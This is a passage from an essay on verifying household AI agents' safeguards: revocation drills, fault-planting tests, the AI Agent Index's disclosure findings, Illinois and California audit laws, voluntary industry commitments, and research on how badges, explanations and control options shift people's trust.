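To test revocation, the engineer cancels the agent's access and checks what still works. Suppose a household agent can act in eight ways: through the inbox, the calendar, the card, two airline accounts, a hotel-booking service, a flight-search agent, and a car-rental payment already scheduled for midnight. After the cancellation, the engineer tries a harmless request through each of the first seven and checks whether the midnight payment goes through. If six stop working immediately, the flight-search agent keeps working for 40 minutes,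 and the payment goes through, reporting that revocation was 75% successful would be misleading, because the payment might cost more than anything the agent could have done in the other seven ways. The engineer can use the 40-minute delay to help calculate how many harmful actions get through.

| Test of the household agent | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trace 30 bookings to a named employee | Most bookings lead to someone who can explain them | Whether anyone would pay the hotel or face other consequences |
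| Plant wrong dates and excess bookings | Staff notice these faults at the hours tested | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
| Cancel access and try all eight ways of acting | These eight are closed, and how quickly | Any access missing from the list |

The tester can find some of the missing access by checking card statements and login histories over the following week.

A system can do well on each test and still be mediocre overall. If the company can trace 95% of bookings, detects 90% of faults and succeeds in 95% of cancellations, and the failures are independent, all three work only about 81% of the time. The company should also run a complete drill, in which someone posing as a hotel complains about phantom bookings and the tester times how long the bookings take to stop.

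The test also has to match how people use the agent. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small change to a program. If a developer reads the change before accepting it, the main questions are whether it is correct and fits the surrounding code. If an agent installs the same change without review, the damage an error could do and the consistency of the agent's behavior matter more. Similarly, a test in which a parent reads each itinerary is weak evidence about an assistant that buys tickets overnight without anyone checking. The company also has to repeat the tests after major updates, since the model that passed last year may not be the one now in use.

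A family can run a small version of the revocation test by disconnecting the agent, asking it to add an event to the calendar, and checking whether the event appears.

### What companies have published

Outsiders rarely see the results of such tests. The best public survey is the AI Agent Index, whose 2025 edition describes products as they were on 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues chose 30 products from 95 candidates. Each was usable without programming skills and was either widely used or made by a major developer. They filled in 45 fields per product using public documents, websites and demonstrations, then gave the companies four weeks to make corrections, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

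| Finding | Products, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed record of actions that users can see | 10 |
| No usage monitoring for users, or only a notice when they reach a usage limit | 12 |
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information found about third-party testing | 23 |

Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, for a total of 240 entries across the 30 products. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these entries. They found information in all eight fields for only one product, Anthropic's Claude Code. Business platforms had the most gaps, with 66% of entries missing, compared with 44% for chat products. Some of these platforms let a customer stop all its agents at once but not stop a single agent, which could make people hesitate to use the control.

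Missing disclosure doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they had confirmed that something was absent. They also warn that they may have missed internal tests. They didn't run experiments on the agents, so they couldn't confirm that a documented stop button works. In Khan's tests of agent frameworks, several stop controls let actions through.

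The more often companies with good safeguards publish their tests, the more a customer should worry about a company that publishes none. Suppose half of all products have a stop control that works well, and no company publishes a good result for a control that doesn't. If companies publish results for only a fifth of the good controls, silence lowers the chance that a product has one from 50% to 44%. If they publish results for four-fifths, silence lowers it to 17%. So many companies now publish nothing that silence is fairly weak evidence against any one of them. It would be stronger evidence if publishing were normal, which is a good reason to require it.

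### Outside auditors

A customer who can't run the tests can rely on someone who has run them. How much that is worth depends on who appoints the checker, what the checker can see, and what happens if the company fails the tests.

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring such checks. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires audits of developers that build the most advanced models and earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with the Act and the developer's internal controls, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier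 AI* adds that the auditor must be competent in the safety of such models, that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and that payment can't depend on the result.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) interprets this as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work. That is the right aim, but developers write the safety frameworks that auditors will hold them to. The Act specifies the topics a framework must address, but a developer will still find modest promises easier to keep. The frameworks also cover catastrophic risks, so an auditor could approve everything without checking whether anyone can stop a household agent from filling a hotel's calendar. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), violations can lead to civil penalties, but the Act gives victims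 no right to sue.

California has concentrated on the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive describes SB 813 as setting out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California must set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out AI audits required by other state laws, though AB 1405 doesn't itself require any audits. Registered auditors can't audit their own work or have financial ties that would compromise their independence, apart from a reasonable fee. They also can't assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit for the same company in the past 12 months.

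The most useful rule in AB 1405 may be that auditors must describe in their report any important gaps in the evidence or access they had. A finding of "no problems" means much less if the auditor never saw the payment system. But the report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are working on the audit. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit.

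Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of the law because the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors. Citizen Portal quotes her warning that a register without clear standards "will breed distrust". Her concern was reasonable, since the final law tells auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The greater danger may be that customers treat registration as proof of quality. The state must publish a statement that registration isn't an endorsement, but people often ignore such statements.

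The other two checks are voluntary. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord isn't legally enforceable, although NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

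| Check | Who appoints the checker | What the checker can see | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Evidence of compliance and internal controls, under access rules in the Act | Civil penalties, but no right for victims to sue |
| California AB 1405 | Usually the company, from the state's register | Depends on the law that requires the audit | A bad auditor can lose its registration; the company's penalty depends on the other law |
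| Embedded evaluators | Presumably the developer | Potentially daily work, including unpublished models | Probably bad publicity |
| White House Accord | Presumably the company | Depends on what each company agrees with its auditor | No legal penalty |

An evaluator embedded in the company could learn the most, because they could plant a fault without warning and watch what happened, while a yearly auditor might only read a report on such a test. But a company that volunteers this access can probably also withdraw it, so customers should ask whether evaluators may publish a bad result without the company's permission.

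In all four cases, the company being checked seems to have at least some say in who checks it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

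The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the way auditors were appointed. Smoke is also easier to measure than the quality of a company's monitoring. But the experiment still gives good reason to worry about SB 315. Banning fees that depend on the audit's result doesn't remove an auditor's incentive to please the client, because the client decides whom to hire next year. Illinois could collect the fees and assign the auditors itself.

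### More trust, or better-placed trust

Outside checks might help people identify good agents, or they might just make people trust all agents more. To distinguish these effects, let *R*₁ be the share of people who rely on an agent with working safeguards, and *R*₀ the share who rely on one without them. The difference

*R*₁ − *R*₀

measures how well people discriminate between the two. If a badge raises *R*₁ from 60% to 80% and *R*₀ from 40% to 60%, the difference is still 20 points, and more people now rely on a bad agent. A published test result that raised *R*₁ to 80% and cut *R*₀ to 20% would triple it.

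Most surveys can't measure this. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues for the University of Melbourne and KPMG, reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About four in five said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had assurance mechanisms such as monitoring, human oversight and independent verification. This shows that people like the idea of assurance, but respondents didn't have to tell a good audit from a bad one, and their answers didn't commit them to anything.

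In the same survey, about two-thirds of respondents used AI regularly, but fewer than half said they were willing to trust it, so stated trust is a poor guide to behaviour.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested whether people were more likely to use a statistical model's forecasts if they could change them. They paid participants to predict students' scores on a standardised test. Participants knew the model was imperfect and had to choose between using its forecasts and making their own. In one of the studies, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. About 70% chose it when they could adjust each forecast, whether the limit was ten points, five or only two.

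Letting people adjust the model's predictions by two points on a 100-point scale gave them very little control, but it increased their reliance on the model about as much as letting them adjust by ten. This helped the participants because the model usually predicted better than they did. With a bad agent, the same effect would be harmful. A company could add a cancel button that works for only ten seconds after each purchase, and families might rely on its agent nearly as much as if they had an hour to cancel.

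Explanations can have a similar effect. Lumbroso describes a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct, raising both *R*₁ and *R*₀. Kim and colleagues later found the same with language models, but people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency. An itinerary with a link to the school's term dates is therefore probably safer than one with a confident paragraph about why the dates are right.

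There is less evidence about liability. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites psychological research in which people placed more trust in more responsible agents. It makes this link part of its framework but doesn't test it on AI agents. It also recommends raising trust with a memorable name, a polite smile and a well-chosen voice, each of which could work just as well for an agent that nobody monitors.

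Making users accountable seems to improve their judgement. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes missed problems or gave wrong instructions. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions followed fewer of the wrong instructions and overlooked fewer of the problems the aid missed. Families often can't prevent an agent's mistakes, so this doesn't mean they should bear the cost. But a promise to refund every mistake could make them less careful. The company would pay for that carelessness, and so would the hotel if the refund covered only the family.

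Badges can even attract untrustworthy companies. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared websites with a TRUSTe privacy seal to sites without one. Using separate data on website safety, he found that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. TRUSTe did little to verify the sites it certified, and a dishonest site may have more to gain from looking safe than an honest one. The result concerns one lax certifier, but a register of auditors could have the same problem if the auditors compete by being easy to satisfy.

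### If the safeguard disappeared

One philosophical test applies to all these cases. Jacovi and colleagues hold that if trust in an agent is warranted, changing the agent's trustworthiness would, at least in principle, change how much people trust it. Robert Nozick similarly proposed in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that someone knows a thing only if they would not believe it if it were false. So we can ask whether the family would trust the agent less if the company removed the safeguard.

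Suppose the company stops monitoring its agents at night to save money and tells nobody. A family that relies on a badge on the website will trust the agent as much as before, but one that reads an independent tester's quarterly results will learn, perhaps three months late, that staff no longer catch faults planted at 3 am.

The test is too strict for rare accidents. In Ernest Sosa's example, someone drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and believes it will soon be in the basement. She would still believe this if the bag got stuck, but most people would say she knows it when the bag falls as usual. Similarly, a family can reasonably trust a stop button that has worked in 1,000 drills, even though it wouldn't know about a freak failure on the 1,001st attempt. The test is more useful for changes a company might choose to make, such as cutting night staff or letting an audit lapse.

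Researchers could run the test as an experiment by giving volunteers an agent and a small budget. They would randomly vary whether somebody monitors the agent and whether the volunteers see independent test results, then measure how much money the volunteers let the agent spend without checking. If the results are useful, volunteers who see them should let the agent spend less when nobody is monitoring it than when somebody is. If they let it spend the same amount either way, the results have only reassured them.
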